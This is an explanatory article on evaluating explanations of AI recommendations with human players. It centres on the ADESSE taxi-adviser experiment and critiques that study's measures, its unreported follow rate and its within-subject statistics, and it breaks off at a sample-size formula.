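# Testing explanations of AI advice in games: satisfaction, decision time and achieved reward

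## AI advisers, explanations and how people test them

Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, developed a method of explaining an AI system's recommendations to a taxi driver, and they turned the driver's task into a game to test the method on people. A computer model divides the city into a grid of 20 by 20 square cells. Every ten minutes of a nine-hour shift, the driver can stay put or move up to two cells in any direction. Each time, the AI system marks the cell where it recommends going next, but the driver may choose another. The driver earns 10 points for dropping off a passenger and loses 1 point for each step without one.

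An adviser agent is software that recommends an action for a person to accept or refuse. Such software can advise police on where to patrol or firefighters on where a wildfire will spread. The person may have good reason to refuse, such as a road closure missing from the software's data. But people also refuse good advice because it looks odd to them. An explanation is information shown with a recommendation to convey why the system made it. It is supposed to make people less likely to refuse good advice, but whether it does has to be tested.

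### How the adviser arrives at a recommendation

The taxi adviser has two parts. The first is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. It predicts how many people will request a taxi in each cell during the next step, based on recent requests, the date and hour, the weather and nearby points of interest. The second part uses those predictions to recommend a move, which it learned to do through reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score.

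*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary. The state is the information available at one moment, here the taxi's location, the number of requests the network predicts in each cell, and the number of other free taxis in that cell. An action is a move the taxi can make. The reward is the number returned after the action, here +10 for a drop-off or −1 for a step without a passenger. The policy is the adviser's rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole shift.

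A policy based only on the next reward would be poor. A driver without a fare loses a point by crossing to the railway station, but may earn several fares there ten minutes later. The Q-value includes these later rewards. It is the adviser's estimate of the total reward if the taxi takes a given action in a given state and then follows the policy. Later rewards usually count for slightly less. The taxi adviser multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a 10-point drop-off ten steps away adds about 9 points to the current Q-value.

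Training starts from poor estimates of the Q-values and corrects them move by move. In Q-learning, the basic form of the method behind the taxi adviser, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward that followed and s′ the new state. The max picks out the best action a′ in the new state, γ is the discount of 0.99, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the current estimate for driving north is 4. The taxi drives north, loses a point, and arrives in a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10. This one move puts the value of driving north at −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, which is 4.9 above the estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that gap, to 4.49. Over a long run of simulated moves the estimates improve, and the adviser recommends whichever action has the highest Q-value.

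A city grid has far too many possible states for a table of Q-values, so a second neural network estimates them. Its estimates need explaining because it produces only one number per move, and nobody, including its developers, can tell from its internal weights why north scored higher than east. The numbers also depend entirely on the scoring rule, so the top-rated move may be the wrong one for a driver with an aim that the rule leaves out, such as finishing the shift near home.

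### What an explanation can show

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers on explaining such systems by whether they explain a single action, a stretch of play or the whole policy. A driver facing one recommendation will probably ask about that action. A common way to explain an action is feature importance, which scores how much each input, or feature, contributed to the output.

Two general-purpose methods for computing such scores come up often. One is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only near that input.

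*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a single prediction and the model's average output among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the values could become known.

Either method yields a list of numbers, which is nearly unreadable for 400 cells, so a saliency map displays them as a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made early saliency maps for image recognition in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They ranked the pixels of a photograph by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's score for a given kind of object. On the taxi grid, cells replace pixels, and the shading of a cell indicates how much information about it, such as the recent requests there,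 influenced the recommendation.

Such a map shows what the recommendation depended on but not what would happen if the driver refused it, so a driver may study it and still not know what to do with it. Explanations of the policy provide some of this missing information. Schleibaum and colleagues draw an arrow in every cell to show the move the adviser would recommend if the taxi were there, with predicted demand and the other taxis unchanged. A driver considering a move east can check the arrow in the eastern cell, and if it points back west, the detour probably wastes a step. The arrow does not show how many points the driver would lose by taking the detour.

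*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that highlighted features and states can be hard for non-experts to interpret, and that future work should explain strategy instead. This is plausible, but it is a claim about people and needs to be tested with them.

### Why computed measures are not enough

Much research on explainable reinforcement learning evaluates explanations without human participants. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe an overwhelming preference for computed measures, such as fidelity (how closely an explanation matches the model's actual behaviour), the size of an explanation and the time a computer needs to produce it.

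Faithfulness and speed matter because an unfaithful explanation misleads, and one that takes several minutes to compute is no use to a driver who has to move now. Lundberg and Lee prove that, within a broad class of methods, only one way of dividing a prediction among the input features meets three conditions, one of which is that the shares and a base value add up exactly to the model's output. But the theorem doesn't address whether people understand the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out that if hundreds or thousands of features matter to a prediction, nobody can be expected to grasp why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. They added that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience.

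An explanation can change a driver's score only by changing what the driver does. If the driver was going to follow good advice anyway, even an excellent explanation adds no points. An explanation helps when it leads the driver to accept a good recommendation they would have refused, or to refuse a bad one they would have accepted. It does harm when it has the opposite effect, for example by making a poor recommendation look well founded. Which of these happens depends on what the driver already believes about the city and the adviser, and those beliefs cannot be calculated from the model alone.

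Gyevnar and Towers therefore want researchers to judge explanations by observable behaviour, against a stated goal and for a stated audience. They are nearly as critical of studies that do recruit people but only ask their opinions, because a high clarity rating reflects the user's opinion without measuring the explanation's practical effect.

### Satisfaction, speed and better choices

A game lets researchers collect both opinions and behaviour. After a round of play, they can record how satisfied the player was with the explanations, usually by questionnaire. They can also record the decision time (how long the player took to choose an action) and the achieved reward (the points earned under the scoring rule).

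Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or products, had separated these outcomes years earlier. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (2019) notes that interest in explaining the output of decision-support software goes back decades. For recommender systems, the original statement is *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2007), which sets out seven possible advantages of an explanation facility and describes how existing measures could capture them. Their later paper, *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, defines each of these aims, with satisfaction as ease of use or enjoyment, efficiency as faster decisions, and effectiveness as good decisions. The other four aims are transparency, trust, persuasiveness and scrutability, which means letting users tell the system that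 it is wrong.

The aims are kept apart because they can conflict. A long list of a camera's features may help a buyer choose well, but it slows the buyer down. "Customers who bought this also bought" reveals something about how a shop's software works but gives little indication of whether the item is any good, while "It is a funny comedy" helps a buyer judge the item but reveals little about the software. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore insist that evaluators state which aim they are testing and use a measure that fits it.

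Effectiveness is the hardest quality of an explanation to measure. Some later studies adopted a procedure from Bilgic and Mooney, in which a user rates an item, such as a film, from the explanation alone, tries it, and rates it again. A fall from 4 stars to 2 means that the explanation made the film seem better than the user found it, and no change means that the explanation was fair. Counting accepted recommendations would be easier, but that mostly measures persuasiveness, because a persuasive explanation gets people to accept bad films as well. Asking users whether the explanation helped them is also easier, but their answers may be hard to distinguish from general satisfaction.

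A single experiment can measure all three outcomes. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, Zhong and Negre (2024) timed how long people took to rate a film based on its explanation, compared that rating with the one they gave after seeing the film's full details, and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

In the taxi game, points replace the second rating. Everyone plays under the same scoring rule, so researchers don't need to ask whether the driver enjoyed the result. Points are still a noisy measure of good choices, since a sensible move can lead to a kerb with no passenger. The follow rate, which is the share of steps on which a player takes the recommended action, has the same problem as counting acceptances, because a high rate is a good sign only if the advice was good.

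### Comparing one explanation with another

If players average 95 points with an explanation on the screen, that score alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. People can do well without any explanation, as Gyevnar and Towers observe about task scores in general. Researchers therefore need a baseline, a condition to compare the explanation with. They can use the bare recommendation to test whether explaining helps at all, or an older type of explanation to test whether one explanation works better than another.

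Researchers can then assign people to conditions in two basic ways. In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one condition, and researchers compare the groups. Players differ a good deal in skill and patience, so a group that happens to contain more habitual gamers may score higher whatever explanation it saw, and it takes many participants for such differences to even out. In a within-subject design, every participant goes through every condition, and researchers compare each person's performance across conditions. This removes stable differences in skill from the comparison, so a smaller sample is often enough. However, players who learn the game in the first round may do better in the second for that reason alone, so researchers usually have half the participants take the conditions in the opposite order (counterbalancing).

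Studies usually report results as means, standard deviations and p-values. Suppose five players score 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The mean is the sum of their scores divided by five, which is 100. The standard deviation describes how far scores typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from 100 and add the squares to get 1,000. We then divide by four, one less than the number of players, to get 250, and take the square root, which is about 15.8. If the scores were 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the mean would still be 100, but the standard deviation would be only about 1.6. A 5-point advantage is large when the standard deviation is 1.6 but easy to miss when it is 15.8.

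The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions made no difference. For example, ten people might play with both a new explanation and a baseline, and nine of them might score higher with the new one. If the two were equally good, and ignoring ties, each player's result would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways, and in 22 of those at least nine tosses land on the same side, whether heads or tails. The p-value is therefore 22/1,024, or about 0.02. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

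A p-value depends on the number of players as well as the size of the benefit, so it doesn't measure how large the benefit is. A gain of half a point can produce a tiny p-value with thousands of players, while a real gain of ten points may well miss the threshold with only a dozen. Missing the threshold in such a small study is poor evidence that the explanation did nothing. People also often misread the p-value as the probability that the explanation is useless.

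## The taxi game: a within-subject test of two kinds of explanation

Schleibaum and colleagues presented their method, ADESSE (short for "advice explanations in complex repeated decision-making environments"), at the AI conference IJCAI in August 2024. In their experiment, 28 people played the taxi game twice, once with ADESSE's explanations and once with saliency maps from LIME. The players rated ADESSE higher and chose their moves faster with it. They also scored 8 points more on average with ADESSE, but that difference was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold.

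### The adviser behind the game

The adviser's demand predictor uses 20 inputs to estimate how many people will request a taxi in each cell over the next ten minutes. Seven describe the cell: its two grid coordinates, the number of points of interest in it, and the number of requests there now and 10, 20 and 30 minutes ago. The other 13, such as the hour, the weekday, the temperature and whether it is a public holiday, apply to the whole city. Schleibaum and colleagues trained and validated the network on records of 186 million yellow-cab trips in New York between January 2015 and June 2016. On test data, its estimates were off by 1.26 trips per cell on average.

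The records contain only completed trips, so they omit people who waited for a cab and gave up. The network therefore learned to predict completed trips, and it probably underestimates demand where cabs were scarce. The researchers acknowledge this, but they knew of no other public dataset with so many trips.

A second network takes the predicted requests and the number of free taxis in each cell, and estimates a Q-value for every possible move. The researchers trained it with dueling double deep Q-learning, a refinement of Q-learning. Basic Q-learning tends to overestimate these values because each update uses the highest estimate, which favours actions the network currently overrates. The "double" version uses one network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, so an action overrated by the first is less likely to be overrated by the second. The "dueling" version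 has two branches near the network's output. One estimates how good the taxi's situation is regardless of its next move, and the other estimates how much better or worse each move is than the alternatives. The researchers also stored 15,000 past moves for the network to learn from repeatedly.

They tuned the settings by hand and did not try to build the best possible taxi adviser, since they wanted to study explanations. On test data, the adviser acting alone earned 6.85 points per step, which means a fare on about 71% of steps if every step gives either 10 points or −1. The advice was therefore decent, but a driver could still improve on it.

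ADESSE assumes that the adviser tries to maximise the reward and does not deceive the driver. It also assumes that the task takes place on a grid, with a limited set of situations and moves.

### What ADESSE puts on the screen

An ADESSE explanation consists of a map of the city and short lists that the player can open. The software follows the policy forward a few moves from the taxi's current cell and labels the cells along the way. In the example that Schleibaum and colleagues print, A is the taxi's location, B is the recommended next cell, and C to F are the cells after that. When the player selects a label, the software lists the inputs that contributed most to the demand predictor's output for that cell. The researchers suggest showing the top six.

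They rank the inputs by Shapley value, which SHAP computes. SHAP is slow, but here it only has to explain a few predictions, each with 20 inputs. A player who selects B might learn that the forecast there depends mostly on requests ten minutes ago and the hour of the day. This helps the player judge whether the forecast is believable, but it doesn't explain why the adviser prefers B to another cell with a similar forecast.

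The colours of the map summarise the information that the second network receives. For each cell g, the researchers calculate an index from the predicted requests ρ(g) and the free taxis τ(g):

φ(g) = 0.75 × ρ(g) / τ(g) + 0.25 × ρ(g) × |G| / Σρ, if τ(g) > 0

φ(g) = 0, if τ(g) = 0

Here |G| is the number of grid cells and Σρ is the sum of the predicted requests across them. The first term is the ratio of demand to supply in the cell, a standard measure in the taxi trade. The second compares the cell's demand with that of an average cell. The researchers chose the weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

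In a grid of 400 cells with 800 predicted requests, the average cell has 2 requests. A cell with 6 predicted requests and 4 free taxis has a demand-supply ratio of 6/4 = 1.5, which contributes 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 to the index. Its demand is three times the average, which adds 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, for a total of 1.875. An average cell with 2 requests and 2 taxis would have an index of 1, so the busier cell looks nearly twice as attractive.

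The formula gives an odd result when no taxis are free. With 1 free taxi instead of 4, the same cell has an index of 5.25. With none, the index drops to 0, and the cell gets the darkest red on the map, the same colour as a cell where nobody wants a taxi. Setting the index to 0 avoids dividing by zero, but a driver would presumably want to go to a cell with six likely passengers and no competitors. The researchers do not discuss this case, and it is unclear how often it came up in the game.

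The second network receives the requests and taxi counts separately, not the index, and combines them in its own way. The heatmap therefore shows how a sensible person might interpret the same numbers. The advice looks reasonable when it matches the colours. A mismatch gives the player a reason to doubt the advice but doesn't explain what the recommendation was meant to achieve.

On top of the colours, ADESSE draws the arrows that show the policy's preferred move from every cell. Their shade of grey indicates how much the choice of move matters there. The measure, called state importance, comes from work by Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor on agents that teach other agents with a limited amount of advice. It is the gap between the best and the worst Q-value in a cell:

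I(g) = max Q(g, a) − min Q(g, a)

If all moves from a cell have the same Q-value, the gap is zero and advice is worthless, because all moves are equally good. To turn the gaps into shades, the researchers rescale them so that the least important cell on the grid gets 0 and the most important gets 1. For example, if the best move from a cell has a Q-value of 60 and the worst has 45, the cell's importance is 60 − 45 = 15. If importance ranges from 3 to 27 across the grid, the rescaled value is (15 − 3) / (27 − 3) = 0.5, and the arrow is mid-grey.

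A dark arrow is easy to misread. It means that the worst move from the cell is much worse than the best one, but few drivers would consider the worst move. If the best move has a Q-value of 60, the second-best 59 and the worst 30, the arrow may be dark even though a driver who prefers the second-best move gives up only one point. The shades are also rescaled at every step, so some arrow is always the darkest, even when the choice of move matters little anywhere in the city.

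Someone has to write a new index for each task, because the index depends on the subject matter. Schleibaum and colleagues did this for a second environment, in which an aircraft fights a forest fire. This index combines a cell's fuel level and its predicted fire risk, both between 0 and 1. For a burning cell, it is minus the product of the two, so it is most negative when both are high. For a cell that is not on fire, it is (1 − fuel) × (1 − risk), which is highest when both are low. They used the fire environment only for computational tests, such as measuring the size of the explanations, so all their findings about people come from the taxi game.

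### The baseline: five maps from LIME

For the comparison, the researchers treated the whole adviser as a black box. They used LIME to score each input's influence on the advice and displayed the scores as five saliency maps at every step. One map showed how strongly the current number of requests in each cell influenced the recommendation. Schleibaum and colleagues do not list all five maps, but they probably covered the only five predictor inputs that describe conditions in a particular cell, which are the four request counts and the points of interest. If so, four of the five maps concerned the same quantity at ten-minute intervals.

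SHAP was an obvious alternative to LIME, especially as ADESSE itself uses it for the lists, but the researchers ruled it out because it was too slow when applied to the whole adviser. In their computational tests, SHAP had not finished after two minutes for most of the models, while LIME took seconds.

On the 20 by 20 taxi grid, a LIME explanation was more than three times as large as one from ADESSE by the researchers' own measure (2.81K against 0.84K). They write that they considered the LIME maps overwhelming and unlikely to help people decide, so they chose a baseline they already thought was poor.

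The two explanations also differ in much more than size. ADESSE shows what the policy would do elsewhere, combines demand with competition from other taxis, and lets the player ask about particular cells. The LIME maps do none of this. An advantage for ADESSE could come from any of these features, or just from showing one map instead of five, and the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

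### How the experiment worked

The 28 participants were adults who spoke fluent English and were not colour-blind, since both explanations rely on colour. Their average age was about 29. Each played a taxi driver trying to earn as many points as possible. The screen showed the taxi's location as a yellow square, its previous location in black and the recommended cell in blue. Players moved the taxi with buttons and could see the points they had earned so far. The advice appeared in both conditions, and only the explanation changed.

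A trial lasted twelve steps, or two hours of simulated driving, compared with 54 steps in a full shift. Every participant played one trial with each type of explanation. A randomly chosen half started with the LIME maps and the other half with ADESSE.

During each trial, the researchers recorded the average time a player took to choose a move, the total points, and the follow rate. They also asked players to rate the explanations on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), using seven statements that they had adapted from an explanation satisfaction scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues. According to these statements, the explanations:

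- help the player understand how the adviser computes its advice
- are satisfying
- are sufficiently detailed
- are sufficiently complete, so that the player has all the information needed to decide
- are actionable, meaning that they help the player know how to decide
- let the player know how reliable the adviser is
- let the player know how trustworthy the adviser is

The last two statements are easily confused with a measure of trust. A player who concluded from the explanations that the adviser is untrustworthy could still agree strongly that they reveal how trustworthy it is.

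Schleibaum and colleagues hypothesised that with ADESSE, players would give higher ratings, choose their actions faster, and earn a higher total reward. They stated no hypothesis about the follow rate. They compared the ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each player's two answers by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly go in the same direction. For time and points, they used a paired t-test, which compares the average difference within players with how much that difference varies between players. They required a p-value below 0.05 in each case.

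### What the players did

All seven average ratings were higher for ADESSE, and every difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). The results for time and points follow.

| Outcome | ADESSE, mean (standard deviation) | LIME maps, mean (standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per move | 38.78 (15.90) | 52.82 (27.72) | 0.0070 |
| Points per trial | 98.18 (13.18) | 90.18 (18.13) | 0.0796 |

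The researchers give no unit for the times, but they are almost certainly in seconds. If so, players took about 14 seconds (27%) less per move with ADESSE, or nearly three minutes less over a trial. It is unclear whether the times include the computer's preparation of the explanation.

Schleibaum and colleagues suggest that players preferred ADESSE because its explanations are shorter and more informative, and that they took longer with LIME because five maps take longer to read. Both suggestions are plausible. If the second is right, much of the time saved with ADESSE was reading time, and players may have spent just as long weighing up their moves. The researchers offer no explanation for the difference in points.

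### Eight points, or less than one fare

The scoring rule makes it possible to translate the points into passengers. Suppose that a taxi completes at most one fare per step, and that every step without a fare costs a point. A driver with f fares in twelve steps then scores

10f − (12 − f) = 11f − 12

Each extra fare adds 11 points, because the driver gains 10 and avoids the 1-point penalty for an empty step. The 8-point difference between the conditions is therefore about 0.7 of a fare per trial. Players completed roughly 10.0 fares with ADESSE and 9.3 with the LIME maps. The maximum score is 120 points, for twelve fares, so players were already doing well with the LIME maps and a better explanation could improve their scores only to a limited extent.

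The translation is approximate. If every step gave either 10 points or −1, the combined score of 28 players would be 336 less than a multiple of 11. The published averages imply combined scores of 2,749 and 2,525, and neither fits, so some steps must have counted differently. The most likely reason is that some rides lasted longer than ten minutes, since a step with a passenger still on board brings neither a reward nor a penalty. The difference would still be less than one fare.

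An extra 0.7 of a fare every two hours would matter to a working driver if the gain were real and lasted, but the experiment doesn't establish either. The p-value of 0.0796 is weak evidence for a benefit, and with such a small experiment it is certainly not evidence that there was no benefit.

The abstract gives a more confident impression. In it, Schleibaum and colleagues write that players were "significantly more satisfied" with ADESSE, earned a higher reward and needed less time for each move. Most readers will conclude that the experiment established all three effects, although "significantly" strictly applies only to satisfaction and the average reward in this sample was higher. The introduction contains almost the same sentence. The researchers give the p-value for the reward only in the results section, where they conclude that the data "partially supports" their hypothesis. By the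 threshold of 0.05 they had set for all tests, the result did not support it. The wording is the same in the preprint and the conference proceedings, so anyone who cites the paper from its abstract is likely to overstate the finding on reward.

### The missing follow rate

The most serious gap in the published results is the missing follow rate, the percentage of steps on which a player took the advised action. Schleibaum and colleagues say their goal in the game was to find out how far the explanations influence whether people follow the advised actions. They recorded the follow rate for each player but report no results for it, not even an average for each condition.

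Without this number, we can't tell how the explanations helped players earn the extra points, if they did. Perhaps ADESSE persuaded players to accept more of the advice, and the advice was good. Or players may have accepted the same share of the advice but become better at spotting bad recommendations. The difference matters because persuading people to accept more advice helps only when the advice is good.

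The omission is more frustrating because players appear to have outscored the adviser. They earned about 8.2 points per step with ADESSE and 7.5 with the LIME maps, while the adviser averaged 6.85 on its test data. If these scores are comparable, players in both conditions must have overruled the adviser at the right moments. They may well not be comparable, because the adviser's average comes from a different set of runs and the researchers do not report where in the city or at what hour the players' trials began. Starting in a busy district in the evening would raise anyone's score. The researchers also do not report whether both trials began in the same situation. If they did not, a luckier start in one trial would add noise to the difference in points between the two explanations.

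A third trial in which the adviser played alone from the same starting points would have settled the matter. The experiment also had no trial with advice but no explanation, and none without advice. The first omission is more important, because five maps at every step may have distracted people so much that they played worse than they would have with the blue square alone. ADESSE could then have beaten LIME by distracting people less, without helping anyone. A trial without advice would have shown whether the adviser helped the players at all.

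### Questions about the questionnaire and the sample

Schleibaum and colleagues describe the procedure in two ways that do not quite match. In the main text, players rate the explanations directly after each trial. In the preprint's appendix, which lists the questions by step, players answer questions in steps 3 and 5 about how closely they followed the advice, how confident they were of having chosen better when they did not follow it, and what their strategy was. The satisfaction statements come only in step 6, apparently after both trials.

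The timing could affect the ratings. A player who has seen only one explanation has to judge it by itself, but one who rates both at the end is in effect comparing them, and may well exaggerate the contrast or guess which one the researchers invented. The main text is explicit about the order, and the list in the appendix may simply group the questions by topic. But the seven ratings are the strongest result in the paper, so it would be good to know exactly when people gave them.

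It is also unclear how the researchers checked attention. According to the main text, each participant answered three attention-check questions. The appendix contains four multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as which colour marks the taxi and whether the goal is to raise or lower the reward, none labelled as an attention check. The researchers do not report how many people answered incorrectly or whether they excluded anyone. They also write that players had an incentive to choose the best action, but do not say whether points were worth money.

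The sample was small and fairly uniform. Of the 28 participants, 18 lived in Germany, 6 in Israel, 3 in the United States and 1 in Finland. Twenty-two had a university degree, including 11 with a master's and 3 with a doctorate. The researchers state in a footnote that they recruited from the demographic group that drivers for services such as Uber represent, but they do not report whether any participants had driven for a living. People with degrees may find a heatmap covered in grey arrows easier to read than most drivers would. Experienced drivers already know where to find passengers, so they might gain less from either explanation.

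The data to answer many of these questions exist. In the appendix, Schleibaum and colleagues mention two accompanying files, one with every participant's game logs under both conditions and one with the questionnaire responses. The logs should make it possible to calculate the follow rate and to check whether the players who gained most followed more of the advice and whether the order of the trials made a difference. In the proceedings version, which has no appendix, they link to a code repository that they describe as a prototype implementation of ADESSE, but they don't mention the logs.

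## Trial order and paired statistics in a two-trial study

Counterbalancing the order of the taxi trials keeps practice and fatigue from favouring either explanation. It gives less protection if a player learns something from one explanation and still uses it when shown the other. Schleibaum and colleagues also published enough figures to calculate how much having everyone play twice improved the precision of the results.

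### What counterbalancing cancels

A simple model treats each player's score in a trial as a sum of four parts:

score = person + period + condition + carry-over

The person part is the player's general skill. The period part covers anything that differs between first and second trials regardless of the explanation, such as practice or tiredness. The condition part is the effect of the explanation shown in the current trial. Carry-over is the lasting effect of the explanation from the previous trial, so it is zero in a first trial.

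Let s be a player's skill, and let p₁ and p₂ be the period effects for the first and second trials. A and L are the effects of ADESSE and the LIME maps while they are on screen, and c(A) and c(L) are their carryover effects.

| Order | First trial | Second trial | ADESSE score minus LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADESSE first | s + p₁ + A | s + p₂ + L + c(A) | A − L − (p₂ − p₁) − c(A) |
| LIME first | s + p₁ + L | s + p₂ + A + c(L) | A − L + (p₂ − p₁) + c(L) |

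Skill drops out of the last column because each difference compares a player with themselves. The period effect, p₂ − p₁, has a minus sign in one row and a plus sign in the other, so it disappears when we average the rows:

average difference = A − L + [c(L) − c(A)] / 2

The result is the true difference between the explanations plus half the difference between their carry-over effects, so it is unbiased if the carry-over effects are equal.

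Suppose that a typical player scores 90 in a first trial with the LIME maps, that ADESSE adds 8 points while it is on the screen, and that practice adds 6 points to any second trial. Suppose also that players learn which districts are busy from ADESSE's coloured map and arrows, and that this knowledge adds 10 points to their next trial. They learn less from the LIME maps, and what they learn adds only 2 points.

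Players who start with ADESSE score 98 and then 90 + 6 + 10 = 106 with the LIME maps, so ADESSE looks 8 points worse. Players who start with the LIME maps score 90 and then 90 + 6 + 8 + 2 = 106 with ADESSE, so ADESSE looks 16 points better. The average is a 4-point benefit, half the true one. The more players learn from ADESSE in the first trial, the higher they score with the LIME maps in the second, which lowers the measured benefit of ADESSE.

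If players instead came to depend on the arrows and felt lost without them, c(A) would be negative and the experiment would overestimate ADESSE's benefit.

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, consider a similar case, in which an innovative problem-solving prompt in the first session changes how people approach problems in the second. They show that the usual estimate is a weighted average of the effect in first trials and the effect in second trials. Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison in first trials, but the comparison in second trials is fair only if the carry-overs are equal, which researchers usually can't verify in advance.

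The model is also too simple because it assumes that an explanation adds the same number of points for a beginner as for a practised player. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, warns that treatments may work differently at different levels of practice, and that counterbalancing cannot then separate the effect of the treatment from that of practice. In the taxi game, for example, a player who has learned to score 110 of the possible 120 points can gain at most 10 more from an explanation.

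### Evidence that one game changes the next

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how much people change between games. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports 709 games from 32 people, none of whom had recent experience with the game they played. Twelve played Four in a Row, eleven played Othello on a small board, and nine played CircleCat, in which the player builds walls to trap a cat before it escapes. Everyone completed at least 11 games.

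The researchers compared each move with an obvious but short-sighted one, such as the Othello move that flips the most discs at once. The median player began to choose better moves than these within the first ten games. All 12 Four in a Row players chose the best move, as computed by a program, more often in their last three games than in their first three. If players were as likely to get worse as to get better, all 12 would improve in about one in 4,000 experiments. Ten of the 11 Othello players improved in the positions where the choice mattered most, and all nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route.

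These games had no AI adviser, and a taxi trial differs from a game of Othello. But the taxi players had only two trials, and Schleibaum and colleagues mention no practice trial, so the players were probably still learning throughout. The period effect would cancel if players learned equally from both explanations, but a map with an arrow in every cell probably teaches a beginner more than five maps of feature weights do.

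Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, found a less obvious kind of influence. In their naval game, the player commands five aircraft. One AI adviser recommends how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommends how many to send against the enemy's. Players decide once a minute for up to seven minutes, and a decision may not affect the score until several minutes later. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played two practice games and then six test games.

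Players with a risky approach changed it more often after a bad result than cautious players did. Heavy defeats also led to more cautious play in the next game than clear wins did (p = 0.043), but the difference was not significant for milder results. Scores depended mainly on when players sent aircraft to defend, and those who sent them late and gradually did best. But after a bad game, many players delayed their attack and left their defence unchanged.

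Some of this may be due to the order of the games. Their difficulty followed a fixed sequence in which an easier game always came after a hard one, so players may have been responding to the new game as well as to the previous result. Still, the finding suggests how carry-over could arise in the taxi experiment. If the LIME maps lead to a poor first trial, the player may conclude that the advice is bad and ignore it in the second trial, however well ADESSE explains it. Ho and Min include this kind of carry-over in their analysis, and counterbalancing doesn't prevent it. It may be weaker in the taxi game, where players see their points after every move and can more easily tell what went wrong.

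### What pairing does for precision

Despite these risks, a within-subject design can give a much more precise result. *Cross-over trials*, by the health statistician Martin Bland, illustrates this with a 1963 trial of pronethalol, a drug for angina. Twelve patients counted their attacks during four weeks on the drug and four weeks on a placebo. One patient had more than 300 attacks in each condition, and nobody else had more than 79 in either. An analysis that ignores which two numbers belong to the same patient gives p = 0.4. But 11 of the 12 patients had fewer attacks on the drug, and a test based on that count gives p = 0.006.

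The standard error expresses this gain in numbers. It measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value through chance alone. For the average difference between the paired scores of n people, it is

SE = √[(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) / n]

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and r is the correlation between each person's two scores. The correlation is near 1 if people who do well in one condition also do well in the other, and near 0 if one score says nothing about the other. A higher r means a smaller standard error. With r = 0, the formula gives the same result as for two separate groups of n people. In such groups, as *A scientific review on advances in statistical methods for crossover design* (2024) points out, large differences between people inflate the standard error.

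Schleibaum and colleagues do not report r, but we can calculate it from their t-tests. The t value in a paired test is the average difference divided by its standard error. For time, the difference is 14.04 seconds and t is 2.918, so the standard error is 14.04 / 2.918 = 4.81. With the published standard deviations of 15.90 and 27.72 and n = 28, the formula gives an r of about 0.42. The same calculation for reward gives about −0.08.

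| | Time per move (seconds) | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit of ADESSE | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Standard error | 4.81 | 4.39 |
| Correlation r | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Standard error if r were 0 | 6.04 | 4.24 |
| 95% interval | 4.2 to 23.9 | −1.0 to 17.0 |

Players who were slow with one explanation tended to be slow with the other, so pairing each player's two times made the comparison more precise. A study with two separate groups would have needed about 44 people in each, or 88 in total, to match the precision achieved with 28.

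Players who scored well in one trial were no more likely to score well in the other, so the paired comparison of reward is about as precise as a comparison between two separate groups of 28. The design still needed half as many participants, because each person supplied two scores.

With 28 pairs, the 95% intervals extend 2.05 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If we repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value, provided there is no bias. The time saved per move could plausibly be from 4 to 24 seconds. For reward, the plausible range is from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17 (about one and a half fares). These intervals allow only for chance, and unequal carry-over would shift them.

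A correlation near zero is surprising if skill matters at all. Luck could explain it, and so could the period effect. If players improve with practice, they score lower with whichever explanation they see first, ADESSE or the LIME maps, and this lowers r. Counterbalancing removes the period effect from the average difference, but the effect still adds to the noise in an ordinary paired t-test.

Bland recommends also estimating the period effect and removing it from the noise, since there is nothing to lose. In one of his examples, a 20-patient trial of the drug nicardipine, this lowers the p-value from 0.056 to 0.045. In the taxi game, if players scored 12 points more in their second trial than in their first, roughly one extra fare, the adjustment would have reduced the p-value for reward from 0.08 to about 0.045. Schleibaum and colleagues report no results by order, so we don't know how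 much players improved.

### How many players the reward question needs

The power of an experiment is the probability that it produces a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For paired scores, the number of people required is roughly

n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / size of the effect)²

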